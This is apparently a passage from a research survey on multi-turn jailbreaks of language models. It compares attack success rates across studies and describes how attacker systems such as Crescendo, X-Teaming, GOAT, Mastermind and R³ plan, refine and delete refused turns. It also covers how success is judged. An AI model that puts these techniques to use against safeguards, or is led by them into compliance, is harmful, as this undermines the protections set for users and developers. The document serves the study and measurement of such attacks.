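An attack's success may depend less on the conversational strategy than on the model it targets. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested five families of conversational strategy on 15 commercial models for the technology company Cisco. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role play. Within each family, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points.

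### Evidence that conversation weakens refusal

Many researchers also think the conversation itself makes a target more likely to comply. According to Zhang and colleagues, by the time the attacker asks for something openly harmful, the target may have accepted parts of the framing or written material that makes it less likely to refuse.

Sun and colleagues state the claim most exactly. In their threshold model, the same request meets a stricter threshold as a single message than it does in a conversation,

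$$\tau_{\text{single}} < \tau_{\text{conversation}}.$$

Their reason is that safety-training data contains few long conversations with complicated contexts, which is a case of mismatched generalization. This is plausible, but they present the inequality as an intuition and don't measure it. The claim about disguise is separate, because an attacker could still use the history to make the last message look harmless even if the threshold never moved.

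Li and colleagues' 2024 study is the best-known evidence that defences that block most automated single-message attacks can fail against people in conversation. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B in a chat window, using 240 HarmBench requests. They succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences where automated single-message attacks had reported single-digit success rates. On the three defences that the researchers could test both ways, the red-teamers' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks, including PAIR and GPTFuzzer, even though the combined rate counted a request as a success if any of the six worked.

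The study changed several things at once, though. It compared human attackers with automated ones, and up to three people tried each request for up to 30 minutes each, with no limit on the number of messages. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison. They also report that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. Experienced attackers seem to prefer several turns when they are free to choose, but they may not have needed them. As follow-up experiments, the researchers suggest limiting people to a single message and condensing successful conversations into one message.

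MultiBreak compares conversations with single messages without giving either the advantage of a human attacker. Song and colleagues tested their scripted conversations against single messages that another automated attacker had written for the same forbidden requests. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. On the subjects where single messages had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points.

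These figures probably overstate the effect of conversation. The single messages came from a different attacker model, so the two sets differ in quality of wording as well as length. Song and colleagues also selected conversations that had worked on a group of test models, but they describe no such selection for the single messages. The success rates also depend heavily on the judge. On a small DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83.3% of the MultiBreak conversations as successful and another counted 26.6%.

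The Cisco tests cover newer and stronger models. Conley and Chang sent each of the 15 models 2,006 single prompts, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the whole group. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversation. These are the rates in percent for some of the models:

| Target model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
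| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

A developer who tested GPT-5.4 only with single prompts would have badly underestimated its vulnerability to multi-turn attacks. An earlier Cisco study found a similar gap in models with downloadable weights. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that multi-turn attacks on those models had success rates from 25.86% to 92.78%, between two and ten times the single-message rates.

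But all three Amazon models resisted conversations much better than single prompts. This would suggest that conversation doesn't weaken refusal in every model if the two tests were equally hard, but they may well not have been. The single prompts and the conversations came from separate test sets, and the researchers had deliberately included single prompts with high success rates. Perhaps those prompts happened to work especially well on the Amazon models. A difference in difficulty could also explain why other models did worse in conversation, and Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal. Their findings are a good reason to test models both ways, but they don't show why the two tests gave different results.

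### Successful conversations folded into one message

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, carried out the second of the experiments that Li and colleagues had suggested. They took the 537 successful human conversations that Li and colleagues had published and used fixed rules to combine the attacker's messages in each into a single message. The method, M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), has three versions, and they tested all three on four models. If the attacks had depended on drawing the target in gradually, success rates should have fallen sharply.

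| Target model | Original conversation | One folded version (lowest to highest) | Best of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2–85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 59.2–63.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 86.8–88.8 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2–88.6 | 95.5 |

The headline result is that conversations folded into single messages succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, up to 17.5 points above the original conversations. Those figures come from the last column of results, where the researchers counted the most harmful of three replies for each conversation. The folded attack therefore had three chances to succeed, while the original had one.

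The fairer comparison is between the original conversation and a single folded version. Across the twelve such comparisons, three for each model, the folded message did better in six and worse in six. The differences ranged from −7.8 to +14.3 points, with an average gain of less than two. Folding a conversation into one message therefore made little difference overall, even though it removed every intermediate reply.

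Ha and colleagues' judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and counted 0.25 or more as a success. If only a perfect score counts, the folded message did worse than the conversation in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, for example, the success rate was 31.7% for the conversation and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the folded messages, possibly because the target had to answer several questions in one reply and gave each of them less detail. Conversation may therefore help an attacker get a fuller answer even where it isn't needed to avoid a refusal.

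The original conversations may also have been at a disadvantage because their messages were fixed. Li and colleagues removed the model's replies from their data before publication. Another model that receives the same messages in order gives different replies, so the human attacker's follow-ups, which a live attacker would have adjusted, may no longer make sense.

The more important limit is that every conversation in the collection had already succeeded, after a person had spent up to half an hour trying things on a model and watching how it responded. Folding a conversation into a single message keeps the wording that came out of that work. M2S therefore shows that an attacker often doesn't need a conversation to deliver a successful attack, but it can't show that the attacker could have found the attack without one.

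Gibbs and colleagues avoided the problem of selection by writing new attacks and sending the same words either as one message or divided over several turns. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and labelled the replies by hand. On average, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%. Among replies in which the model had understood the question, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%.

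The average difference is small, but the differences for individual models are larger. Among attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one form, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only when whole. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only when whole and none only when divided. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that resistance to one form doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. But they ran each prompt only once, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try. If they had run the *same* form twice, some attacks would also have worked only once, and without that comparison it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to chance.

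Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of conversation directly, but it tests only splitting a request across messages. The prompts relied on a cipher, and most of the early messages gave the target little to agree with or build on. Gibbs and colleagues point out that a pattern like Crescendo, in which each reply becomes material for the next question, has no natural single-message equivalent. The small average effect they found is therefore little evidence of how well gradual escalation works.

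### Context, attempts and wording

Conversational attacks might succeed more often for three reasons. The first is *accumulated context*, where the earlier exchanges, especially the target's own replies, make the target more likely to comply with the next message. This is the only one of the three in which the conversation itself weakens refusal. The second is *more attempts*, since each message is another chance to get a compliant reply by luck. The third is *better wording*, where the attacker learns from the replies how to phrase the request, and the resulting text would work just as well in a single message.

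More attempts alone can greatly raise an attack's success rate. Song and colleagues measured how many of their scripts succeeded within one, five and ten tries. On Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 48.0% to 80.1% to 86.1%, according to one judge. The scripts stayed the same between tries, so neither better wording nor a longer conversation can explain the increase. A study that gives the conversational attacker more tries could therefore find a 30-point gap even if conversation had no effect on refusal. Zhang and colleagues also found that budgets change how conversational attacks compare with one another.

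The M2S results suggest that wording matters more than context, at least for getting past a refusal. If the attacks had succeeded mainly because of the target's earlier replies, removing those replies should have reduced their success much more than it did. However, the conversion may itself have disguised the requests and made up for some of the lost context, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The safest reading is that conversation is a good way to search for an attack, but its direct effect on refusal is uncertain and probably differs between models.

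A better experiment would start with one attacker model holding conversations with a target about a fixed list of forbidden requests. The researchers would keep every conversation, including the failures, so that they didn't select for success. They would then send the attacker's messages to fresh copies of the same target in four ways:

- as a conversation, with the target's original replies in place;
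- as a conversation, with short neutral text instead of those replies;
- as one message containing all the attacker's messages;
- as the last message alone.

Each arrangement would get the same number of tries, and the same judge would score all the replies without knowing which arrangement produced them. The attacker's words are identical in the first two arrangements, so a higher success rate with the original replies would be direct evidence that accumulated context helps the attack. If the single combined message succeeded as often as the full conversation, the wording would be the better explanation. Testing the last message alone would show how much the attack depends on what came before it.

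To measure the effect of the number of attempts, the same attacker model would also need to try the same requests using only single messages, each in a fresh chat. It would read the target's replies between tries, as PAIR does, and could send as many messages in total as the conversational attacker. If the gap in success disappeared under equal message limits, the conversational attacker's advantage came from having more attempts. The four replays could help explain any gap that remained.

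The researchers would need control over the conversation history to replace the target's replies. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, but Li and colleagues note that developers with programming access to a model may be able to edit its earlier replies. Anyone running an open model can also do this. The researchers should run each arrangement at least twice to see how often identical inputs give different results before attributing a difference to the conversation.

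## How one attacker model joins strategies to a conversation

An attacker model that uses strategies in a conversation has to decide how to approach the request, what to write next, whether the last reply helped, and what to do if it didn't. Most published attacks bundle these decisions into one program, so it is hard to tell why one attack beats another. For MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues split five multi-turn attacks into the same five components, which they could then swap between attacks.

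### Five parts and one cycle

- The *strategy*, $\pi$, describes the general approach, such as a role for the attacker to play or a path from broad questions to specific ones.
- *Message generation*, $G$, turns the strategy into the next message.
- *Evaluation*, $E$, scores the reply. This is the job of the in-loop judge.
- *Refinement*, $U$, rewrites a message that failed, without moving on to the next step.
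- *Flow control*, $C$, decides whether to continue, retry, go back, start again or stop.

For a forbidden request $x$ and a target model $M$, one cycle of the attack is

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}), \quad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \quad e_t = E(r_t, x), \quad a_t = C(H_t, e_t).$$

The attacker writes the message $q_t$ from the strategy, the request, the conversation so far and the earlier scores $e_{<t}$. The target replies, the judge scores the reply, and flow control picks the next action, $a_t$. If the action is a retry, refinement replaces the message, $q_t \leftarrow U(q_t, e_t)$, and the attacker sends the new version. The sign $\sim$ means the attacker samples its message, so the same inputs can produce different messages. For a static attacker, $G$ uses only $\pi$ and $x$.

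The strategy $\pi$ has no turn number in this formula because it stays the same throughout the conversation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, add a separate step for changing it. Leaving out a term for attacks that run several conversations at once, the step is

$$\pi_t \sim \mu(\cdot \mid \pi_{t-1}, H_{t-1}),$$

where $\mu$ is the attacker's rule for updating its strategy. An attacker can keep one strategy for a whole conversation, choose again at every turn, or draw on a library of strategies that worked before.

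### A worked example

Suppose a company has told its cooking assistant never to discuss minestrone, and an attacker wants the recipe. This attacker chooses a strategy at each turn, and a judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or nothing relevant) to 5 (the whole recipe). An invented run might go like this:

| Turn | Strategy | Reply | Score | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weakened request about Italian vegetable soups | Helpful, but too general | 2 | Continue |
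| 2 | Plain question about this soup's ingredients | Refusal | 1 | Delete the exchange and change strategy |
| 2, second try | Request disguised as part of a family story | Ingredients without quantities | 3 | Continue |
| 3 | The same story, continued | A long description of the family's kitchen | 2 | Keep the strategy and refine the message |
| 3, second try | The same story, with more attention to the cooking | Quantities and most of the method | 4 | Continue |
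| 4 | Request that relies on the history to collect the pieces | The whole recipe | 5 | Stop |

The two failures needed different repairs. At turn 2 the approach was wrong. At turn 3 the approach was still working but the conversation had drifted, so a small change to the message was enough. An attacker that retried only after refusals would have missed the second problem because it involved no refusal. The attacker sent six messages in total to produce the finished four-turn conversation.

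### One plan for each conversation

The attack in *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses its strategy before the conversation begins. A planner model writes a batch of plans for the forbidden request, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and steps that lead from a neutral subject to the goal. For the soup, one plan might make the attacker a food historian and another a nurse who plans hospital meals. The planner gets its earlier plans as input when it writes new ones, which helps it avoid repetition.

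An attacker model then carries out one plan, writing each message after reading the latest reply. A verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score stays level or rises, the attacker moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, another component writes a critique of the message and uses it to revise the message. If the plan runs out of steps while the attacker still has turns left, the planner adds more steps with the same persona and setting. X-Teaming can also start a new conversation with a different plan.

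X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, using ten plans per request and up to seven turns per conversation. Rahman and colleagues also varied the number of plans in attacks on a small Llama model that they had trained to resist multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty, and did not rise further with fifty. They take this as evidence that an attacker needs a sufficiently diverse set of strategies.

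But every extra plan also gives the attacker an extra conversation, and this test can't separate the effect of a new idea from that of another attempt. The test was also small. HarmBench has 41 standard requests outside its test portion, so each one changes the success rate by 2.4 percentage points. In the same series of tests, the success rate with ten plans was 70.7% with a limit of seven turns and 92.7% with a limit of eight. One more turn seems unlikely to help that much, so chance may have affected these figures considerably.

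### A new choice at every turn

GOAT, an attacker model built at Meta, chooses jailbreak techniques during the conversation. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave the model seven known techniques, each with a name, a definition and examples. They include fictional scenarios, instructions about how the reply should begin, and mixtures of safe and unsafe requests. The attacker can use one technique or combine several in a message.

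Before each message, GOAT's attacker model writes down its observations about the last reply, the conversation's progress towards the goal, and the strategy it will use next. The target receives only the message. Because the attacker assesses its own progress, GOAT has no in-loop judge and is the closest of these systems to a single model running the whole attack. Pavlova and colleagues report that GOAT needs a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo.

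They tested GOAT on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another standard collection, with at most five turns per conversation. Given ten conversations per request, GOAT succeeded at least once on 97% of the requests against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. It beat their version of Crescendo on every target, although the five-turn limit probably hurt Crescendo more, which is designed to build up slowly.

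In successful conversations with Llama 3.1, GOAT usually opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a more even mix of techniques by the last turn. This suggests that GOAT adapts to the conversation, but it doesn't show that adapting caused the success, because the attacker had all seven techniques in every experiment. A version with only the hypothetical scenario might have done nearly as well. GOAT also depends on a capable attacker model. Weaker models sometimes responded to their own strategy as if someone had said it to them, instead of carrying it out.

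A newer system, *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), gives the attacker less freedom. It sorts 31 techniques into phases and uses a separate model to check each reply for signs of refusal, cooperation and disclosure, which determine when the conversation moves to the next phase. Shen and colleagues argue that it is hard to find out what worked in earlier attacks because two runs of the "same" attack can go in quite different directions. AMT-X succeeded about 29% to 36% of the time when confined to its early phases, and 97.6% of the time when it could also use the later ones. But the later phases add turns as well as techniques, so part of the gain may come from having a longer conversation.

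### A library of conversation strategies

*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Mastermind, which stores strategies from earlier conversations, much as AutoDAN-Turbo does for single messages. It first collects them by attacking Llama 3.3 70B with 200 forbidden requests that don't appear in the later tests. After a successful attack, a model describes the strategies used in the conversation in general terms, leaving out the subject. Mastermind then groups similar descriptions and merges the duplicates.

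When a new request arrives, Mastermind looks up combinations of strategies that worked on similar requests. It represents a combination as a row of ones and zeros, $s \in \{0,1\}^N$, with one entry for each of the $N$ strategies in the library. A 1 means that the attack uses the strategy. The goal is to find

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} F(s; x),$$

where $F$ is the highest score that any reply receives when Mastermind turns the combination into a plan and carries out the conversation.

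A library of 30 strategies has more than a billion combinations, too many for Mastermind to try them all, so it uses a genetic algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring combinations, mixes pairs of them and makes small random changes. With five strategies, for example, it might mix 11000 and 00110 to get 10010, then switch on the last strategy to get 10011. GPTFuzzer similarly merges and alters templates, but Mastermind combines descriptions of strategies and leaves the wording to a model.

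Within a conversation, Mastermind works more like X-Teaming. A planner writes the steps and the expected kind of reply to each, an executor writes the messages, and a controller compares each reply with the expected one. The controller can continue, request a better message or abandon the plan. Most of the recombination therefore happens between conversations.

Mastermind averaged an 87% success rate on HarmBench across 15 target models, compared with 70% for X-Teaming. Against GPT-5, the rates were 60% and 44%. The comparison depends on the limits placed on each attack. X-Teaming reached only 52% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these tests, but 96.2% in Rahman and colleagues' own tests, where it had 50 plans per request.

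Li, He and colleagues also added Mastermind's parts one at a time, using 50 requests and GPT-5 as the target. The executor alone succeeded on 30%. Adding the planner raised this to 46%, the controller to 56% and the library to 66%. In a separate test of library size, success rose from about 36% with no stored strategies to 66% with all of them.

Mastermind without its library scored 56% in one of these tests and 36% in the other. The version that scored 56% could analyse a failed conversation and revise its plan, which may explain the difference. If so, the library adds about 30 points to the success rate when the attacker can't learn from its failures, and about 10 when it can. Replacing DeepSeek V3 with Llama 3.3 70B as the planner mattered just as much, cutting the success rate against GPT-5 from about 65% to about 30%.

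### Attacks as tools

An attacker can also choose among whole attacks. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) gave an agent (a model that works by calling tools) access to Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming as three sets of tools. The tools propose messages and score replies, while the agent decides which exchanges to keep in the conversation. This design could let an agent switch attacks partway through a conversation, but Dou and Yang tested each attack separately, so they did not measure how well a mixture would work.

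X-Teaming succeeded on 65.0% of 200 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B in its original form, and on 76.0% when the agent ran it. The agent succeeded on 47 requests where the original had failed, and failed on 25 where the original had succeeded. In 36 of the 47 new successes, the agent had deleted at least one exchange from the history the target sees. Dou and Yang think these deletions explain the improvement. A refusal that stays in the conversation may well make another refusal more likely, but the count of 36 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent deleted exchanges in failed conversations.

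They then gave the target model tools of its own. Under the agent's control, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76.0% to 55.5% and Crescendo's from 91.0% to 78.0%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. An attack's results in a plain chat therefore don't reliably predict its results against an agent. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on.

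### Remembering rejected attempts

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deletion more directly. Its attacker, R³, deletes a turn from the target's history unless the reply scores higher than any earlier one, up to a limit on retries. Deletion is possible because a developer with programming access to a model resends the whole conversation with each new message and can leave parts out. The attacker keeps a short summary of what it tried and why it failed.

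The researchers compared R³ with three altered versions, allowing each up to 20 queries per run and five runs per request:

| Does the target's history lose failed turns? | What does the attacker keep about them? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A short summary | 51.1% |
| Yes | The judge's explanation | 48.3% |
| Yes | Nothing | 36.1% |
| No | A short summary | 35.6% |

Deleting failed attempts from the conversation the target sees and keeping them in the attacker's memory help only when done together. This makes sense, because an attacker that forgets a failed approach may try it again, and a target that can see its earlier refusals has a reason to continue refusing. The form of the memory seems to matter much less. The figures are averages over two sets of requests, one of which has only 15 tasks, so a single task in that set moves the average by 3.3 points, more than the gap between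 the top two rows.

R³ also beat GOAT and Crescendo under the same query limit. On HarmBench with GPT-4o as the target, it succeeded on 42.2% of requests within five runs, compared with 15.6% for GOAT and 6.7% for Crescendo. Crescendo reached 78.6% against GPT-4o in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but the two groups used different attacker models and judges, so only comparisons within each study are very informative. The R³ experiments tested only older targets, from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generations.

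The same paper casts doubt on the common assumption in flow control that a higher score means the attacker is closer to success. R³'s judge scores replies from 0 to 100. On HarmBench, conversations that had left the lowest fifth of the scale were two to five times as likely to succeed later as those that had not, but further increases in score added little. Of the conversations that reached the top fifth without immediately succeeding, only 8.7% succeeded later, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score was between 40 and 60.

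Novikova and colleagues blame the rule that each accepted reply must beat the previous best. In the soup example, a reply with everything except the cooking time might score 90. The sensible next step is to ask for the time, but a reply with only the time would score lower, so the attacker would reject it. They suggest using the score only to check whether the target has started to engage, or resetting the standard once the score is high.

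### Swapping the parts

These systems differ in so many ways that their success rates can't show which part matters most. Zhang and colleagues made the best attempt so far to find out by swapping components. They compared five attacks, including Chain of Attack, which plans several series of messages and checks how close each reply is in meaning to the forbidden request.

| Attack | Strategy | When it writes its messages | What guides flow control |
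|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | After each reply | Refusals |
| X-Teaming | New for each request | After each reply | Scores |
| ActorAttack | New for each request | In advance | Refusals |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Fixed | In advance | Refusals |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | In advance | Similarity to the request |

They started with Crescendo, using GPT-4o as the target and allowing five turns and 20 queries per request. They tried each attack's message generator and kept the best, then did the same for refinement and flow control. Message generation accounted for most of the variation in success. Crescendo's generator was the strongest, and replacing it with another attack's lowered the success rate substantially. Refinement and flow control had moderate effects.

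The two strongest generators, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, are also the only two that write each message after reading the previous reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why they did better. That is a reasonable guess, but a comparison of five generators that differ in many other ways is not enough to confirm it. The swaps also required simplifications that may have disadvantaged the attacks that plan ahead. For example, ActorAttack's generator had only one actor, and Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door each had a single planned series of messages instead of several.

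Li, Wulianghai and colleagues' experiments had a broadly similar result. Success depended more on how deliberately an attack organised its goal across the turns than on matching increases in context or queries. If this holds generally, a longer conversation doesn't help much unless the attacker has a good plan for it.

The best combination in the swaps was Crescendo's message generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Zhang and colleagues called it CrescendoX and tested it on 21 target models, with 159 HarmBench requests each. It beat both of its source attacks on 19 of them. These are some of the success rates in percent:

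| Target model | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 78.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 | 38.7 | 25.2 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1 | 49.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 0.6 |

The researchers chose the parts using only GPT-4o, so the results on the other 20 models are good evidence that the combination works more widely. Where CrescendoX beat both of its source attacks, its lead over the better one ranged from 37 points on Qwen 3.5 Flash to a single request on Gemini 3 Pro. Plain Crescendo did better on two models, both of them Claude models on which X-Teaming hardly worked. Perhaps the parts that CrescendoX took from X-Teaming are a poor match for those models.

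In this test, none of the attacks could start a new conversation after a failure. This restriction weakens X-Teaming more than Crescendo because X-Teaming relies on trying one plan after another. CrescendoX outperformed X-Teaming within a single conversation, but the results don't show that it would beat the full version of X-Teaming, which has dozens of plans.

### Whether an attacker needs many strategies

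CrescendoX uses a single fixed strategy. To test whether a pool of strategies is worth building, Zhang and colleagues ran two attackers up to 15 times on each request. One used Crescendo's generator with the same strategy every time and a high temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random. The other used X-Teaming's generator with a different strategy for each run. Both used the same refinement and flow control.

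Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's generator improved more slowly as it worked through its strategies, but ended up doing about equally well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need an explicit pool of strategies, since random sampling from one strategy can also produce a useful range of conversations.

This result weakens the case for diverse strategies less than it seems to, because the two attackers differed in their generators as well as in their source of variety. The component swaps had already shown that Crescendo's generator was better. X-Teaming's attacker caught up despite its weaker generator, possibly because its strategies changed. The missing experiment would compare Crescendo's generator using a pool of strategies with the same generator using only one.

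Crescendo's one strategy, gradual escalation, is also very broad. It leaves open who is asking, why and in what setting, all of which an X-Teaming plan specifies. In the soup example, Crescendo might still pose as a historian in one run and a nurse in the next. Both attackers would then use diverse approaches, but only X-Teaming would write them down beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this variety by comparing the meanings of messages from different runs on the same request. With GPT-4o as the target, the average similarity of the opening messages was 0.811 for Crescendo and 0.772 for X-Teaming. Averaged over all turns, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.815 and 0.809. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversations with different openings converge as they approach the same goal.

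This kind of measure is more sensitive to the request than to the strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train more varied attackers, compared pairs of attack messages. Changing the strategy while keeping the request lowered similarity by only 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the request and keeping the strategy lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. Two messages that make the same request will score as similar even if their strategies are very different, so the small gap between Crescendo and X-Teaming may hide a larger difference in approach.

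Random sampling also needs an attacker whose messages vary. Li, He and colleagues ran Mastermind's attacker at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness, so Mastermind's library had to supply much of the variety, which may be one reason it helped so much. Training can also make an attacker's messages less varied. Feng and colleagues report that each of their trained attackers tends to settle into a fairly narrow style, although attackers from separate training runs differ noticeably.

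For someone who wants one answer from one model, diversity mainly makes repeated attempts less alike, and a good generator can often do that without a list of strategies. *MJ* (2026), which trains attackers for multi-turn conversations, also found that diversity alone doesn't determine success.

A developer who wants to find a model's weaknesses has a stronger reason to use many strategies. In the CoFiBreak experiments, the strategies most likely to succeed differed between models. GPT-5 mini was most vulnerable to fictional settings, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to requests for step-by-step instructions and to attempts to draw out specific details. Testing with only one of these strategies could reveal many failures in one model but make the other look safer than it is.

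## What counts as a successful attack

Suppose the cooking assistant that must never discuss minestrone answers five messages. Its third reply lists the vegetables and their quantities, the fourth is a refusal, and the fifth is an essay on Ligurian farming. A judge that reads only the fifth reply will record a failed attack, while one that scores each reply separately may count the third as a success or reject it because it has no cooking instructions.

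A single-message attack succeeds if its one reply fulfils the request. Success is harder to judge in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a target can refuse the final request after it has already given useful information, or supply part of the forbidden material without openly breaking a rule. The conversation may also have drifted, so that the last reply fully answers the last message without answering the original request.

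### The last reply or any reply

Researchers use two main rules for scoring a conversation. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on the reply at turn $t$ of the conversation about request $i$. With $R$ requests and $T_i$ turns in each conversation, the two success rates are

$$\text{last reply: } \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} s_{i,T_i} \qquad\qquad \text{any reply: } \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \max_{t \le T_i} s_{i,t}.$$

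Li and colleagues' survey of multi-turn jailbreaks counts an attack as successful if at least one reply scores 4 or more out of 5 (the any-reply rule). *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the last-reply rule but reports results under both, so readers can see how much the choice of rule affects the results.

Whether a success can come on any reply or only on the last one matters a great deal for GOAT, which sent all ten of its allowed messages in every conversation. On HarmBench with GPT-4o as the target, GOAT succeeded on 17.6% of requests when only the last reply counted and 64.2% when any reply did. Crescendo, which stops when its in-loop judge accepts a reply, rose only from 43.4% to 49.1%. With the same final judge, the choice of rule therefore determines which attack scores higher.

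Feng and colleagues defend the last-reply rule by arguing that counting a success at any turn gives a long conversation many chances to succeed by luck. They also argue that an attacker should detect when it has succeeded, which many attackers don't do. SEMA, their earlier static attacker, sends seven messages whatever the target replies. Of its conversations that succeeded at some turn, 10.9% to 30.8% ended with a reply that the judge did not count as a success, depending on the judge and the set of requests.

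The last-reply rule is fairer for comparing attackers because each conversation gets one chance, but it understates the danger a target poses. A person reading the minestrone conversation would notice the quantities in the third reply and would still have them after the target later refused.

### Willing but useless answers

Some early researchers counted any reply without a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one such result, a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

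Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a reply three ratings: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two are on a scale from 1 to 5, which they convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A pancake recipe rated 2 out of 5 for specificity and 4 out of 5 for convincingness scores 0.5, because the ratings convert to 0.25 and 0.75 and the score is their average. A refusal or a cheerful reply with no usable content scores 0.

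Five people rated replies to jailbreak attempts from 0 to 1, giving 1,361 scores to compare with those of automated judges. A program that only searched for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did on average. The judge from the PAIR paper scored them 0.15 higher, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human average. The phrase search also ranked jailbreaks poorly. For attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place less effective jailbreaks higher.

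Souly and colleagues explain the empty answers by showing that many jailbreaks make the target less capable. They sent jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model trained to undo its safety training, which would answer forbidden requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. The same jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. PAIR was one of the few methods that obtained useful answers. It writes its requests in ordinary language, which is probably easier for a target to handle than a cipher or a rare language.

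An attack's measured success rate can still depend heavily on how replies are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into four rare languages on three small open models. Its success rate was 96.0% under phrase matching, the highest of eight attacks, but only 2.7%, the lowest, when a Qwen3 model scored the replies using StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 replies from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

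A low score can still be wrong. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight judging methods on one dataset and found that StrongREJECT recognised only 25.7% of the successful jailbreaks, perhaps because its abstract criteria make the judge too cautious. Which judge is stricter can also depend on the attack. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a trained classifier counted far more of the translation attacks as successful than the Qwen3 judge did. But it counted none of the replies to a science-fiction template as successful, while the Qwen3 judge recorded a 37.3% success rate for that template.

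### A checklist for complete answers

AMT-X, the attack that moves through fixed phases, comes with a judge that separates partial answers from complete ones. Shen and colleagues use three models from different families, which act as grader, critic and defender. They debate each reply for two rounds, and a majority vote settles each item on a checklist. Three items are critical:

- the answer is complete and structured;
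- it contains real values, with no placeholders;
- it gives specific methods, quantities or steps that a person could follow.

An attack is an "overall" success if the response passes at least one critical item, and a "full" success if it passes all three. For example, a minestrone recipe that gives exact quantities but stops before the cooking could pass the second item and fail the first, so it would be only an overall success.

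Shen and colleagues ran AMT-X with all its phases three times, each time with seven requests and six targets. The overall success rate was between 97.6% and 100%, while between 66.7% and 78.6% of the attacks produced a complete answer. The overall rate is the more lenient measure. In the run where it was 97.6%, 78.6% of the attacks produced a complete answer.

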